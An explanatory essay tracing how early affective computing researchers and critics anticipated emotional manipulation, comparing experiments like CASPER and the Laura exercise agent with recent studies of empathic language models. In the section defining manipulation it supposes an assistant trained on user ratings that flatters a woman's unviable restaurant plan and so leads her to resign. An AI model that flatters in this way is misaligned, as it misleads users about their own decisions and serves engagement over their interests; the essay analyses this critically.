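# What early affective computing ethics anticipated about emotional manipulation by conversational AI

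## Affective computing and its first ethical debates

Affective computing is the branch of computer science that deals with human emotion. Researchers in the field build machines that detect how someone feels, display feelings through a face, a voice or a choice of words, or change how someone feels. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), named the field and, in her 1995 technical report *Affective Computing*, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Psychologists use "affect" as a general term for emotion, mood and feeling.

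Concern about manipulation is as old as the term "affective computing". Between 1995 and about 2012, the engineers who built machines with emotional skills, and the philosophers and social scientists who objected to them, made many statements about how such machines might influence their users. None of these writers had seen today's conversational AI, which can hold open-ended dialogue on almost any subject, so what they wrote can be compared with what happened later.

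Picard illustrated these abilities with an imaginary computer that teaches the piano. It recognises interest, pleasure and distress from the pupil's face and other physical signs. It gives harder exercises to a pupil who is pleased and still interested, and it slows down and offers encouragement to one who is frustrated and hitting wrong notes. Picard also wanted the computer to express emotion, as a good teacher does, because enthusiasm is contagious. Expressing an emotion and inducing one are separate abilities in theory, but in this example the computer expresses emotion in order to induce a feeling in the pupil.

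Picard classified affective machines only by whether they could recognise emotion and whether they could express it. She left out a category for inducing emotion because computers and all other media already influence how people feel. The open questions, she wrote, were how deliberately and directly they would do so, and for what purpose. When a student asked whether the whole subject was better left alone, she replied that the worst outcome of recognising and inducing emotion might be manipulation for malicious ends, but that cinema, music, marketing and politics already manipulated emotion for good and bad purposes. Machines that act on emotions of their own, like the murderous computer HAL in the film *2001*, seemed to her far more sinister. The founder of the field thus anticipated emotional manipulation from the outset but considered it a lesser danger. Her argument shows that such manipulation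 is not new, but leaves open whether a machine that adapts to each person might be better at it than a film or an advertisement that is the same for everyone.

Two years later, in the book *Affective Computing*, Picard (1997) added a word to the definition, which now referred to computing that "deliberately influences" emotions. The book also included a chapter on ethics, which *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, by Tuschling and Weber-Guskar, describes as dealing with privacy and manipulation, among other concerns. The added word ties the definition to someone's purpose, which makes it difficult to apply when machines develop behavior that nobody planned.

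### Builders and critics, 1966 to 2012

The first evidence that people respond emotionally to a conversational program came about thirty years before Picard's report. Between 1964 and 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the first chatbot according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Weizenbaum (1966) described how it worked in *ELIZA*. The program scanned a typed sentence for keywords and picked the one with the highest rank. One template attached to that keyword split the sentence into parts, and a second combined some of those parts with stock words to form a reply. For example, "I am very unhappy these days" matched the pattern "I am" plus a remainder, and produced "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The remainder could be anything, since the program attached no meaning to it. If ELIZA found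 no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

The keywords and templates made up a script, and the most famous script imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who lets the client do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can ask to hear more about boats without seeming ignorant of them; the client assumes the question has a purpose. Much of the apparent understanding therefore came from the user. In the sample conversation, a user types that her boyfriend says she is depressed, and the program replies that it is sorry to hear it. A template of a few words was enough to produce this simulated empathy, which means words or signals of understanding and care from a machine, whether or not it has any feeling.

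Weizenbaum had noticed in 1966 that some users were very hard to convince that they were not talking to a human, and he saw a danger in how easily a program could keep up the illusion of understanding. By 1976 he was a critic, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his remark that year that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023) reproduces passages from Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which he describes his surprise at how deeply users became involved with the program and how readily they confided in it. This is thin evidence, because he was describing people he had watched, without a comparison group or a measure of how many reacted this way. The book's main claim was a moral one,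 that computers should not be given the job of making psychiatric judgements even if they could make them correctly.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply to computers and other media the social rules they apply to one another. Their experiments repeated classic studies of how two people behave together, but replaced one person with a computer to see whether the result held. In 1995, Picard reported that Nass and his colleagues had repeatedly found that it did. She concluded that if people already deal with computers socially, computers that recognise and express emotion will be more natural to use.

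Weizenbaum feared for users who mistook the program for something it was not. Reeves and Nass held that people respond socially even to a machine they know to be a machine, so a user with entirely correct beliefs can still be manipulated by flattery or a display of concern. Reeves and Nass were not strictly builders or critics, but builders made more use of their findings.

Picard's group at MIT later built prototypes, including an animated exercise adviser and a program that offered support to frustrated users. In Europe, much of the work was done through HUMAINE, the Human-Machine Interaction Network on Emotion. Its members wanted to lay the foundations for systems that can register, model or influence human emotional states, according to OFAI's *HUMAINE*, a page from a participating Austrian research institute. Influence was an open aim, and one of the project's work packages dealt entirely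 with persuasion.

HUMAINE was a project for people building emotion-oriented systems, and unusually, it brought in philosophers. An audit in its first year found that most partners ran experiments on people, under rules that varied widely, and that most of the engineers were unfamiliar with ethical review. The network set up an ethics committee, which first met in Athens in June 2006. The committee could advise but had no legal power to approve or forbid anything. Early discussions kept turning into debates about the merits of Kant and the utilitarians, so the network settled on four rules of thumb from medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. The network's handbook has five chapters on ethics, according to the contents list given by the e-book seller Ellibs, including one on how emotion-oriented systems affect personal autonomy.

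In practice, the committee worked to protect volunteers. A researcher who made someone sad for an experiment had to bring that person back to at least a neutral mood before they left the building. The committee had no such rule for products, and its members thought that predicting how people would later use the technology was outside a research ethics committee's role. Yet at the network's first plenary meeting, its coordinator had described a "nightmare possibility", a system that reads its users' emotions and selectively strengthens or weakens them, with neither conscience nor empathy. The published response, some years later, was that most problems with persuasive systems looked more mundane and that existing law in most Western countries already covered the most likely abuses.

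Outside the laboratories the tone was harsher. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in 2002 that such machines work by giving a false impression of feeling, and repeated the charge with Linda Sparrow in 2006. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, raised concerns in 2008 about robots as companions and carers for children and the elderly. Sherry Turkle, who had studied people's relations with computers at MIT for decades, warned in 2010 that the "seductions of the robotic" might lead people to avoid friends and family. By 2012 Mark Coeckelbergh could make the question a title: *Are Emotional Robots Deceptive?*

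Cowie, a psychologist who had worked on the HUMAINE handbook, answered the charge of deception from the builders' side in his survey *Ethical issues in affective computing*. He doubted that people read every emotional signal as a report of an inner state, since nobody accuses a doll or the Mona Lisa of lying. He thought people do object to signals that mislead them about how a system will behave. A companion that looks caring invites the user to expect the other things a caring person does, including help that the machine cannot give. Cowie called this reasoning from the part to the whole. The user makes the inference, but it is so ordinary that designers can hardly disclaim responsibility for it.

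This makes the dispute easier to study, because researchers can observe whether people rely on a machine for things it does not do, while nobody knows how to determine whether it feels anything.

### From scripts to trained models

Cowie added that the systems of his day had very few courses of action to choose between. He argued that as long as people build systems to do only a few things, and specify when they should do each, responsibility lies firmly with the builder. Today's assistants do not meet that condition. Most of them run on a large language model, a neural network that developers train on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Developers then adjust it, in part through preference training, which moves the model towards answers that people, or a model of their choices, rate higher. Anyone who wanted to know why ELIZA had said it was sorry could find the line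 in its script and see, more or less, what the person who wrote it intended. A language model has no list of possible replies, so when it consoles a grieving user, nobody has written the words in advance, and its developers cannot read through everything it might say.

Language models also converse differently from ELIZA, which discarded nearly everything the user typed. A language model takes the earlier conversation as part of its input, so it can return to a quarrel the user mentioned an hour before, and it can change subjects without a new script. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar add that such systems are available at all times, and they describe a wide debate about whether the emotional relationships people form with them do good or harm. None of this required the sensors for pulse, breathing and skin conductance that fill much of Picard's report. In a passage on the Turing test, she had noted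 that people can perceive emotion in plain text and that text can arouse it.

In 1995, Douglas Hofstadter described people reading far more understanding into strings of words than is warranted, and Berry thinks this description still fits ChatGPT. That is a fair warning, though the gap between how a system appears and how it works has changed, because a language model's replies plainly depend on what a sentence means, while ELIZA's hardly did.

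### What counts as emotional manipulation

Emotional manipulation is influence through a person's feelings that bypasses their judgement or exploits weaknesses in it. Without the condition about judgement, the definition would include a friend's condolences. It would also conflict with Picard's starting point, that sound judgement needs emotion. She relied on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with frontal lobe damage had lost some of their ability to feel and made worse decisions as a result, spending inordinate time on choices that other people find easy. If she is right, an appeal to emotion is not manipulative in itself. But Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, argues that because affect plays an important part in deliberation, a machine that predicts emotions accurately can manipulate people and restrict their agency.

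Accounts of manipulation disagree about whether it has to be intentional. Much of the early guidance for designers was based on the view that it does. In 1999, for instance, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed that the makers of a persuasive technology should never seek to persuade anyone of something the makers themselves would not consent to be persuaded of. This rule applies to what makers intend, and Picard's word "deliberately" reflects the same view.

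The other view looks at how the influence works on the person who receives it. Cowie's chapter draws on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's idea of procedural independence, which is freedom from factors that subvert a person's ability to reflect and decide rationally. In the HUMAINE chapter on autonomy, Holger Baumann and Sabine Döring derived a test from similar concerns, that an emotion-oriented system should do nothing that its users, as autonomous persons, do not or cannot endorse. They were thinking mainly of how information about people's feelings is used, but the test applies more widely and does not depend on the designer's intentions.

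Suppose a woman shows an assistant her plan to leave a secure job and open a restaurant. The plan has an obvious flaw, since the rent alone exceeds any likely takings. The assistant calls the plan inspiring and praises her courage. Encouraged, she resigns. Nobody at the AI company told the model to flatter. It learned to do so in preference training, because people gave higher ratings to answers that made them feel good. If manipulation requires intention, the assistant did not manipulate her, unless we attribute intentions to the model, which is a separate and much longer debate. But if manipulation depends on how the influence works, this is a clear case, because the praise raised her hopes when she needed to look at the rent.

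The choice also determines what evidence an investigator would look for. Under the first account, the investigator would read company memos and instructions to the model, and would clear a firm whose memos contained nothing incriminating. Under the second, the investigator would examine the conversations and what users did afterwards.

Accounts of the second kind are too broad, because many harmless things, such as background music, lift people's mood without engaging their judgement. Cowie's closing advice to the field, that systems should do nothing users would object to if they understood what was happening, helps to narrow the idea. Most people would not mind learning that a shop plays cheerful music, but the woman with the restaurant would probably object if she learned why the assistant praised her plan. The test is imperfect, because some people will say they know the praise is automatic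 and want it anyway, and it is not obvious that anyone should overrule them.

The second account is still more useful for present-day systems, because the first would clear nearly everything a trained model does by itself. Intention still matters for blame. A company that measures the effect of its model's flattery, and keeps the flattery because users come back more often, has acquired an intention it lacked at the start. Cowie similarly thought that the law and the public would probably hold even a basic research team responsible if it had taken no active steps against foreseeable abuse.

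### Forecasts, mentions and verdicts

Writers on affective computing described many possibilities. Picard's 1995 report describes shoes that sense the lilt in a person's walk and choose music to match, and a wearable computer that whispers to its owner that the other person is not entirely truthful. Counting only the ideas that came true can make a writer look prescient, so a fair assessment needs stricter criteria.

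To count as anticipation, a statement has to come before the systems it is about. Berry's reading of Weizenbaum appeared after ChatGPT, so it can help explain what Weizenbaum meant but cannot add to what he foresaw. The statement also has to be specific enough that some finding could count against it, and there must be evidence to compare it with. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers varied what a machine did and measured the effect on people. Surveys, usage records and reported incidents are weaker evidence, because people who are already lonely or unwell may use such systems most.

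Many well-known passages mention a danger without forecasting it. In 1995 Picard asked whether an outside stimulus could force an emotion on a person, and remarked that the question might evoke thoughts of "potentially harmful mind and mood control". This is only a mention, because she did not claim that it would happen, or to whom. In a footnote of the same report, she wrote that, if she were a betting person, she would wager that computers would someday be better than humans at feigning emotions. This is a forecast, because it predicts the result of a comparison that experimenters can run, although "someday" means that a negative result would only show that the day had not yet come. The HUMAINE coordinator's nightmare was also a mention, while the later assurance that existing law covered the most likely abuses was a forecast, since it could prove wrong.

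A forecast has held if good evidence from current systems supports its main claim. It has partly held if the evidence supports one part and contradicts another, or if the predicted outcome came about in a different way. For example, a prediction that people would grow attached to machines because of their lifelike faces would have partly held if people instead grew attached to machines that communicate only in plain text. A forecast has failed if researchers looked where the effect should have appeared, with methods able to detect it, and found no effect or the opposite one. It is untested if nobody has looked in that way, however plausible or widely accepted it is.

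## How machine displays of care affect people

In 1995, Picard wagered that computers would someday be better than humans at feigning emotions. She gave no reason, and much of her report suggested the opposite. She cited neurological evidence that deliberate and felt smiles use separate neural pathways, so that people with certain brain injuries can produce one but not the other. She repeated a claim that an attentive observer can always spot a false smile, and she thought actors were less convincing when they feigned an emotion than when they were filled with it. She also doubted that computers would ever have feelings, and without feelings a computer could only feign emotion.

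Her student Jonathan Klein made a second prediction in his master's thesis, *Computer Response to User Frustration* (1999), that a computer could comfort an upset person without strong AI, by which he meant knowledge, memory, insight and reasoning equal to an intelligent human's. His results then persuaded him that the computer didn't need a face or a name either.

Klein had started with the question of what a computer should do when its user gets frustrated. Most people he asked wanted it to find and fix the cause. But the cause might be a traffic jam or a quarrel at home the night before. To find it, the computer would have to watch its user almost constantly and reason at least as well as a person, and even people are notoriously bad at working out what has upset them. Klein therefore treated the frustration as a separate problem, which a computer could address without knowing its cause.

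Klein borrowed his method, active listening, from human helpers. The listener puts the speaker's feeling into words, checks that the description is right, and shows that the feeling makes sense. The technique comes from the school of Carl Rogers. ELIZA's best-known script had imitated Rogerian therapists thirty years earlier. Klein's program went further than ELIZA by asking people directly how they felt and basing its reply on the answer.

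### An apology in a text box

Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, tested the program on 70 people, who believed they were trying out a new web-based game and had a chance to win $100. Klein wanted them to care about their scores so, according to his thesis, he told them that the game rewarded intelligence more than reflexes and that they were competing against students from MIT and Harvard.

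Each person spent five minutes steering a character around a maze and picking up treasure. For half of them, the researchers made the character freeze repeatedly while the clock kept running, as if the internet connection were slow. These players later rated their frustration after this first game at 4.8 on average, compared with 3.56 for the other players. The delays increased frustration, though almost everyone reported some.

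The computer then presented one of three questionnaires. The first ignored emotion and asked closed questions about the game, which gave players no chance to mention a delay. The second let players vent by reporting the problem and describing how they felt about it. The third asked mostly the same questions as the second but responded to the player's frustration rating. After a high rating, it displayed "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game" and asked whether that was about right. A player who disagreed got an apology and a choice of better descriptions. Once the player agreed, the program displayed a line of empathy about how lousy it must feel when something outside your control derails a simple game, and a line of sympathy: "This computer apologizes to you for its part in giving you a crummy experience."

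The thesis calls this third version CASPER, short for Computer-aided, Active Support for Personal Emotion Regulation. It had no face, name or personality. It called itself "this computer" and avoided "I", although "my" appeared on one of the correction screens. The researchers used friendly wording in all three questionnaires and designed them to take about the same time, so neither politeness nor length can explain a difference between them. Klein counted four simple sentences of support on two screens.

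Everyone then played the game again without delays. They had to play for at least three minutes and could play for up to twenty, but the game was deliberately dull and they had nothing to gain by staying. The researchers measured how long each person played because they expected people who had got over their frustration to feel better about the game and the computer, and so to stay longer. Among players who had suffered the delays, the average was 967 seconds after support, 698 after the questionnaire that ignored emotion, and 540 after venting. Five of the twelve players in the supported group were still playing when the twenty minutes ran out.

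Across all 70 players in the analysis, support did better than each of the other two questionnaires. If the questionnaires had no effect, differences that large would arise in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. Players who could only vent did not do measurably better than those whose emotions were ignored, so the benefit of support came from the reply.

The reply's effect on players is less clear. Those who received support did not report more satisfaction with the second game than other players. Support also lengthened play among those who had met no delays, and its effect on frustrated players was not significantly larger. This casts some doubt on the idea that the program relieved frustration, because the most frustrated players should then have gained the most. Klein could answer that the game annoyed nearly everybody, and a study of 70 people can easily miss such a difference.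 But goodwill would produce the same pattern, since people may stay longer with a machine that responds considerately to problems it caused, whether or not they feel calmer. Time spent, which has since become a commercial measure, cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### A month with Laura

Klein's players used the program once, for a few minutes. Bickmore and Picard's 2005 paper, *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, described the effects of a display of care that lasted a month. Timothy Bickmore, then at Boston University's medical school, had built what they called a relational agent, a program designed to build and maintain a long-term social and emotional relationship with its user. The agent, Laura, was an exercise adviser in a system called FitTrack and appeared as an animated woman with a synthetic voice.

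People talked to Laura on their home computers for about ten minutes a day. She spoke, and they replied by choosing phrases from menus. Computers of the time understood language poorly, but the menus limited users to a few possible inputs, so the designers could write a suitable reply to each. When a user chose the phrase for not feeling so great, Laura said she was sorry to hear it and invited the user to say more. She could also store facts, such as whether someone liked to exercise with a friend, and mention them on a later day.

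The researchers began with 101 people and divided them randomly into three groups. Everyone got a pedometer, progress charts and educational pages about walking, and one group got nothing else. The second group also had a version of Laura that discussed only exercise. The third had a version that gave the same advice but added small talk, jokes and daily questions about how the user was feeling, with sympathetic replies modelled on Klein's work. This version also referred back to earlier conversations, used friendlier forms of address and appeared closer to the camera.

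Bickmore and Picard measured the relationship with the Working Alliance Inventory, a psychotherapy questionnaire that asks about the bond between helper and client and about their agreement on tasks and goals. They reworded some items so that people who knew that computers do not understand anything could still answer honestly. One reworded item said that Laura understood the user "at least in the best way she can". The averages for the two groups that had Laura were as follows.

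| Measure | Laura without relational behaviour | Laura with relational behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Bond after a week (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 4.51 |
| Bond near the end of the month (1 to 7) | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking for Laura (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Wish to continue with Laura (1 to 4) | 2.04 | 2.52 |
| Chose a sentimental farewell | 35% | 69% |
| Moderate exercise in the last nine days (minutes a day) | 41 | 39 |

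Every difference in the table except the last was statistically significant, but the tests were one-tailed, which means they looked for an effect only in the expected direction and made significance easier to reach. The two groups did not differ on agreement about tasks or goals. The farewell is the most telling result because it records behavior. On the last day, the menu offered a plain goodbye and one in which the user told Laura they would miss her. The relational version doubled the share who chose the second. Three participants, all from the relational group, pleaded with the experimenters to leave the system running.

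*Handling frustration, Relational and Caring computers, Empathy*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching slides from 2015, gives results for individual questionnaire statements. People with the relational Laura agreed more strongly that she cared about them and that they and Laura trusted each other. Differences that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Two other figures on the same slide match the article's results for the least active participants, so the care and trust ratings probably come from about thirty people.

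Users who gave higher ratings for care did not necessarily believe in it. One participant, who called Laura a computer character, said she did not know whether Laura cared or felt anything, "but, it worked for me and I'm happy". Bickmore and Picard wrote that most users took this view, that the end justified the means. They quoted only her in support, however, and another user described Laura as very caring. Their reading fits Reeves and Nass's view, which Picard had endorsed in 2000, that people respond socially even to what they know is a machine.

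FitTrack was meant to increase exercise, however, and the researchers detected no effect of the relational behaviour on how much participants exercised. All three groups exercised on more days during the month and on fewer in the two weeks after it, with no significant difference between them. At the follow-up, 63% of participants were at or below their starting level, and the drop was sharpest in the relational group. Among the least active participants, those with either version of Laura reached thirty minutes of activity on more days in the final week than those without her. Because both versions had this effect, it came from the daily conversation about exercise, with no visible contribution from Laura's warmth.

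Bickmore and Picard reasonably suggested that a bond may not change behaviour unless the two parties also agree on what to do, and that the study was too short and included too few inactive people. The experiment cannot rule out a modest effect on exercise, but it shows that people can come to like and miss an adviser that is no better for them than a colder one.

### The objection to pretended empathy

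If a machine has no feelings, its expressions of concern are a pretence. Klein raised this objection, which he called "absent empathy", against his own work. He asked how it would affect users and the culture as a whole once people routinely used devices that expressed empathy they did not feel.

Klein answered that missing empathy cannot by itself make comfort worthless, and he gave two comparisons. A therapist with a distressed client may be thinking about another patient, or about dinner, while nodding and paraphrasing in the right places out of trained habit. The client still goes home feeling understood, and the therapist counts the session a success. People also take comfort from dogs and cats and read understanding into them, although the animal may have quite different motives and may grasp nothing of what is wrong. In both cases the comfort is real, even though the empathy behind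 it is missing or doubtful.

That seems right, but both comparisons leave something out. A dog makes no statements at all. The distracted therapist can still be jolted into paying attention by a mention of suicide, will see the client again next week, and has professional duties even when she isn't concentrating. Cowie argued that a display of care leads people to expect the other things a caring person does. The therapist can supply many of them even on a bad day, whereas CASPER could do nothing about the delays except apologize.

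Klein did not think he had fully answered the objection. He granted that an automated listener offers a different experience from a trained human one, and he called the long-term effects suspect and unclear. Sympathy troubled him more than empathy because it reports how the speaker feels about the user's situation, which implies feelings and memories that a computer lacks. A statement of empathy describes what the user is going through, and a program can get that right. He also worried that people might become so jaded by automated kindness that they would respond less to human kindness, though he left this as an open question and did not predict it.

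In her 2015 slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Picard quotes a critic's view that empathetic technology must fail because it cannot feel what people feel. She then asks the class for a case in which one person cannot feel what another feels and yet the empathy succeeds. A doctor who has never been in labour, for example, can still be a great comfort to a woman who is. The example shows that comfort does not require a shared feeling, but it supports empathetic machines less than it seems to, because the doctor still wants the patient to be well and will act on that.

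### Current models and the effect of a label

Language models have made Picard's comparison easy to run. A person and a model answer the same plea for help, and readers score both replies. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) did this with 101 Reddit posts seeking support. People with a background in psychology wrote the human replies. A separate group of raters gave these replies an average of 3.71 for empathy, against 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo, 4.14 for Llama 3.1 and 4.20 for Qwen2.5. The gaps are between 0.37 and 0.45 standard deviations, a modest but consistent advantage for the models. All three models were already old when the paper appeared. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that pooled 19 separate estimates and put the advantage at 0.54 standard deviations.

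The word "templatic" in the title means that the models' replies follow a pattern. Klein's agent also offered support through a fixed sequence of moves. A formula may be less of a drawback in consolation than in most kinds of writing, because a person in trouble reads one reply and has no reason to notice that the next person's begins the same way. Someone who talks to the same system every day might notice, however. Laura's users found her repetitive within the month, and a few said the repetition made them less motivated.

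In these comparisons, the quality of the words determines the result. But users of an assistant or a companion app normally know that they are talking to a machine, so the effect of that knowledge on ratings also matters. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) relays a summary by Ong and colleagues of two opposing effects. People rate empathic language from AI as better and feel more heard and better cared for after receiving it, but they rate the same words lower when they learn that an AI wrote them or helped to write them.

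*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) directly tested how people rate relationship advice from human and AI writers. The source labels were sometimes false, so an AI text could appear as human, as AI or with no source given. The researchers expected the AI label to lower ratings for overall quality, emotional empathy (sharing a feeling) and motivational empathy (wanting to help), but not to change ratings for cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels). They also predicted that human texts would score higher on emotional empathy whatever the label, and that an AI label would widen the gap.

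Participants preferred the AI advice for overall quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, even when the advice was labeled, and even when the labels were false. The researchers noted that this conflicts with four studies from 2024 and 2025 that found a bias against AI texts.

These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because an AI reply can lose some credit for its label and still be rated above a human one. The penalty may also be shrinking as people get used to advice from AI, or it may be larger for people receiving comfort than for people grading advice. The results so far do not show which of these explanations is right, but they make it unlikely that an honest label would remove the emotional effect of a model's words.

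Interview evidence is similar. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants called AI empathy a programmed simulation and regarded caring and emotional resonance as uniquely human. They still found the chatbots' understanding and lack of judgement meaningful. Laura's satisfied user had the same attitude toward a far less capable system.

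These findings are weaker evidence on the objection to pretended empathy than they appear. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* argues that learning the source of a response changes people's idea of it but not the response itself, so their ratings reflect what they believe about the machine and cannot establish what the machine is doing. A user's contentment with simulated care therefore does not show that the care is harmless.

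In the interviews on privacy, some participants expected stronger privacy and security protection from a chatbot because it seemed empathic, and a few thought it less risky to confide in one. But a chatbot's tone has no bearing on how the company behind it stores or uses what people type. These users knew that the empathy was simulated and still made the inference described in Cowie's version of the objection. This is worrying because people who make this mistake may disclose more than they otherwise would. The interviews covered a limited number of people, so they do not establish how common the mistake is.

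Picard's wager has held for written language. The handicap that her report described disappears in text, because writing doesn't involve the eyelid muscle that can reveal insincerity. However, raters in these studies judged empathy, which covers understanding and helpfulness as well as emotion. The AI relationship advice came out ahead on other qualities, but neither the AI nor the human writers had an advantage in emotional empathy. Results from text also don't show whether a synthetic face or voice can do as well.

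Klein's prediction has held too. The models that outscored the human writers had no faces, and a Llama model from 2024 fell well short of an intelligent person's memory and reasoning. His own experiment is still better evidence that a very simple program is enough, since CASPER used only dialog boxes and a frustration rating. CASPER could respond only to frustration with one game, while a current language model can respond to a bereavement or a failed exam, and developers can train it to be even warmer.

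### Felt support and lasting benefit

Most of the evidence above concerns whether people feel supported by a conversation, but a person can feel supported and be no better off a month later. Klein claimed only that people may benefit emotionally in the short term, and his measure covered the next twenty minutes. The raters of Reddit replies scored messages to strangers, and their scores do not measure whether a grieving or anxious person slept better, called a friend or went back to work.

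Bickmore and Picard predicted that agents in helping roles could be much more effective if they first built trusting, empathetic relationships with their users. They cited psychotherapy research in which a good relationship between therapist and client goes with better results. In their own experiment, users liked the relational version of Laura more and reported a stronger bond with her, but their exercise figures were no better. One small study from 2005 is not enough to show that the prediction was wrong, particularly as a scripted, repetitive character is a poor stand-in for a current model. Ratings of perceived empathy don't show that it was right either, so this evidence leaves the prediction untested for today's systems.

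The research on therapy is weaker support than it looks, because a good relationship may help clients progress, but progress may also lead them to think better of their therapist. An experiment avoids that problem, and FitTrack's design would still work. For a month or more, one group would receive advice from a warm version of a model, and another would receive the same advice from a plain version. The researchers would then measure what people do after the conversations have stopped.

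## How machines read a user's feelings

A program that comforts people needs some information about their feelings. Klein's program asked users to rate their feelings, and Laura's users picked a phrase from a menu. Early affective computing researchers hoped to build machines that could detect feelings without asking, and they expected to do this by measuring the body.

### From sensor to label

In 1995 Picard wrote that "no one can read your mind (yet)", so she did not expect a computer to measure the thoughts that go into an emotion, but it could measure the physical signs that often come with one. The best-known signs were in the face and voice, and she added pulse, blood pressure, breathing, pupil size and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. Finger pressure might also reveal emotion. Manfred Clynes, whose work she drew on, had recorded how thousands of people pressed with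 one finger while expressing an emotion, and he reported distinct traces for anger, grief and love.

A pattern-recognition program would then turn the measurements into a label. One method Picard suggested was the hidden Markov model, a statistical method that speech researchers already used. It assumes that a person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, such as interest, joy or distress. From examples, the program learns how likely one state is to follow another, and how likely each state is to produce a given measurement, such as a rise in the voice. Given a series of measurements v₁, v₂ and so on, it looks for the series of states s₁, s₂ and so on that maximises the product of all the terms P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × P(vₜ | sₜ). This is the most probable emotional history, given the measurements. The method needs a short list of states, and Picard thought this made emotions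 much easier to recognise than thoughts, whose number has no limit.

She did not expect one model to fit everyone, since people may show the same emotion in different ways. A personal computer would only have to learn its owner's patterns, and it could take the owner's situation into account. A fast pulse is weak evidence of emotion if the owner is climbing stairs, and an owner with savings in a falling stock market is probably anxious.

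Her group later tried this on a single person. As Picard reported in 2003, they attached four sensors to the person's skin in the same way each day for several weeks, to record muscle activity, skin conductance, blood flow and breathing. Their algorithm classified each recording as one of eight emotions and was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It could distinguish emotions that were equally exciting, although many psychologists had believed that such signals reveal only how calm or excited someone is. The task was difficult because the signals for the same emotion could vary more from one day to the next than the signals for two different emotions did on the same day.

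Picard warned against concluding that a computer can recognise people's emotions with 80% accuracy, because the algorithm behind that figure always chose from eight possibilities. She compared it to early speech recognisers that could tell which of eight digits someone had spoken. She also doubted that most feelings have a label. People name storms and blizzards but have few names for ordinary weather, and she thought emotion was similar. She expected machines to recognise the emotional equivalent of a tornado at least as well as people do, but did not expect them to match human labels where no label exists.

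She also mentioned in passing that a computer able to converse could make up for imperfect sensing by occasionally asking a question such as "hey, how's it going?" Today's chatbots get their information mainly from conversation and usually have no sensors.

### Privacy and adversaries

Picard's 2003 article also described an objection from critics of the field. They argued that emotions are private, so any attempt to detect them, let alone manipulate them, would be "the ultimate breach of ethics" and computer users would never accept it. They also said that machines that did this would make people distrust computers in general.

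She answered that it depends on the circumstances. A boss who yells at you wants you to notice his anger, and there is nothing wrong with calming him down by telling him something he didn't know. The case is less simple if you detect his anger secretly and want to change it for nefarious purposes. She agreed that affective machines might mislead customers or violate privacy norms, but did not estimate how likely this was. She did not forecast covert sensing or the loss of emotional privacy, whereas the critics made a bold forecast.

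In its *Statement of Policy for Research Experiments*, the MIT Media Lab pledges to use any reasonable means to protect users of affective systems, including encryption, keeping people's identities separate from data on their feelings, and developing algorithms without storing sensitive information. In *Affective Sensors, Privacy, and Ethical Contracts*, Reynolds and Picard (2004) pointed out that designers decide which emotions a system will recognise and who may see the results.

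Carson Reynolds, Picard's doctoral student, then studied what he called "adversarial" systems, which someone uses to hinder the person whose feelings they detect (Reynolds, 2005). *Adversarial Uses of Affective Computing and Ethical Implications*, his thesis, describes three experiments. In the first, people did a tedious task and could earn more by exaggerating how many problems they had solved. The second was a job interview in which some applicants hid or distorted information. Interviewers earned a reward for hiring honest applicants, and applicants earned one for being hired. In the third, people played a simple poker-like game against an opponent who had extra information about their emotions or about the state of the game.

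Reynolds expected people to perform worse when the system passed their emotional signals to an adversary, and to judge the ethics of such a system differently. The results did not fit these predictions neatly, and people's ethical judgements depended heavily on the context in which they encountered the system. The experiments do not establish that an opponent who can read a person's feelings will generally win. They were still well suited to studying manipulation, because they varied who received the information as well as how much the machine could detect. The interests of a company that runs a companion app can also diverge from the user's, even though the company is not an opponent in a game.

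### What a typed message gives away

Suppose a woman writes to an assistant at 4:10 a.m., "Sorry, me again. Everyone at work has been so kind. Can you make this email to my landlord sound less desperate?"

The apology suggests that she has written often and feels she is a nuisance. Her colleagues' kindness implies that something has happened and that they know about it. She is probably worried about her rent or her home, and she doesn't want the landlord to see how worried she is. "Desperate" is the only feeling word in the message, and she uses it to describe the email.

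The message might follow a death in the family, but a new baby would also explain the hour, the kindness and the shortage of money. A death is much more likely if the assistant has kept a note from last month that her mother was in a hospice, and a birth is much more likely if the note gives a due date. A pulse sensor would help little, because it might detect that she was agitated but could not distinguish a death from a birth.

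Picard had set thoughts aside because a computer could not measure them, but users now type their thoughts out for language models, which infer feelings from them. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes methods that give a model the earlier dialogue to help it interpret an ambiguous emotion. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) presents a system for predicting a person's emotional state before the person expresses it. The system can withhold a prediction, and most of the experiments used only text. Greene's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* (2020) lists how often people send messages and how quickly they reply among the signals that developers have tried to link with emotion.

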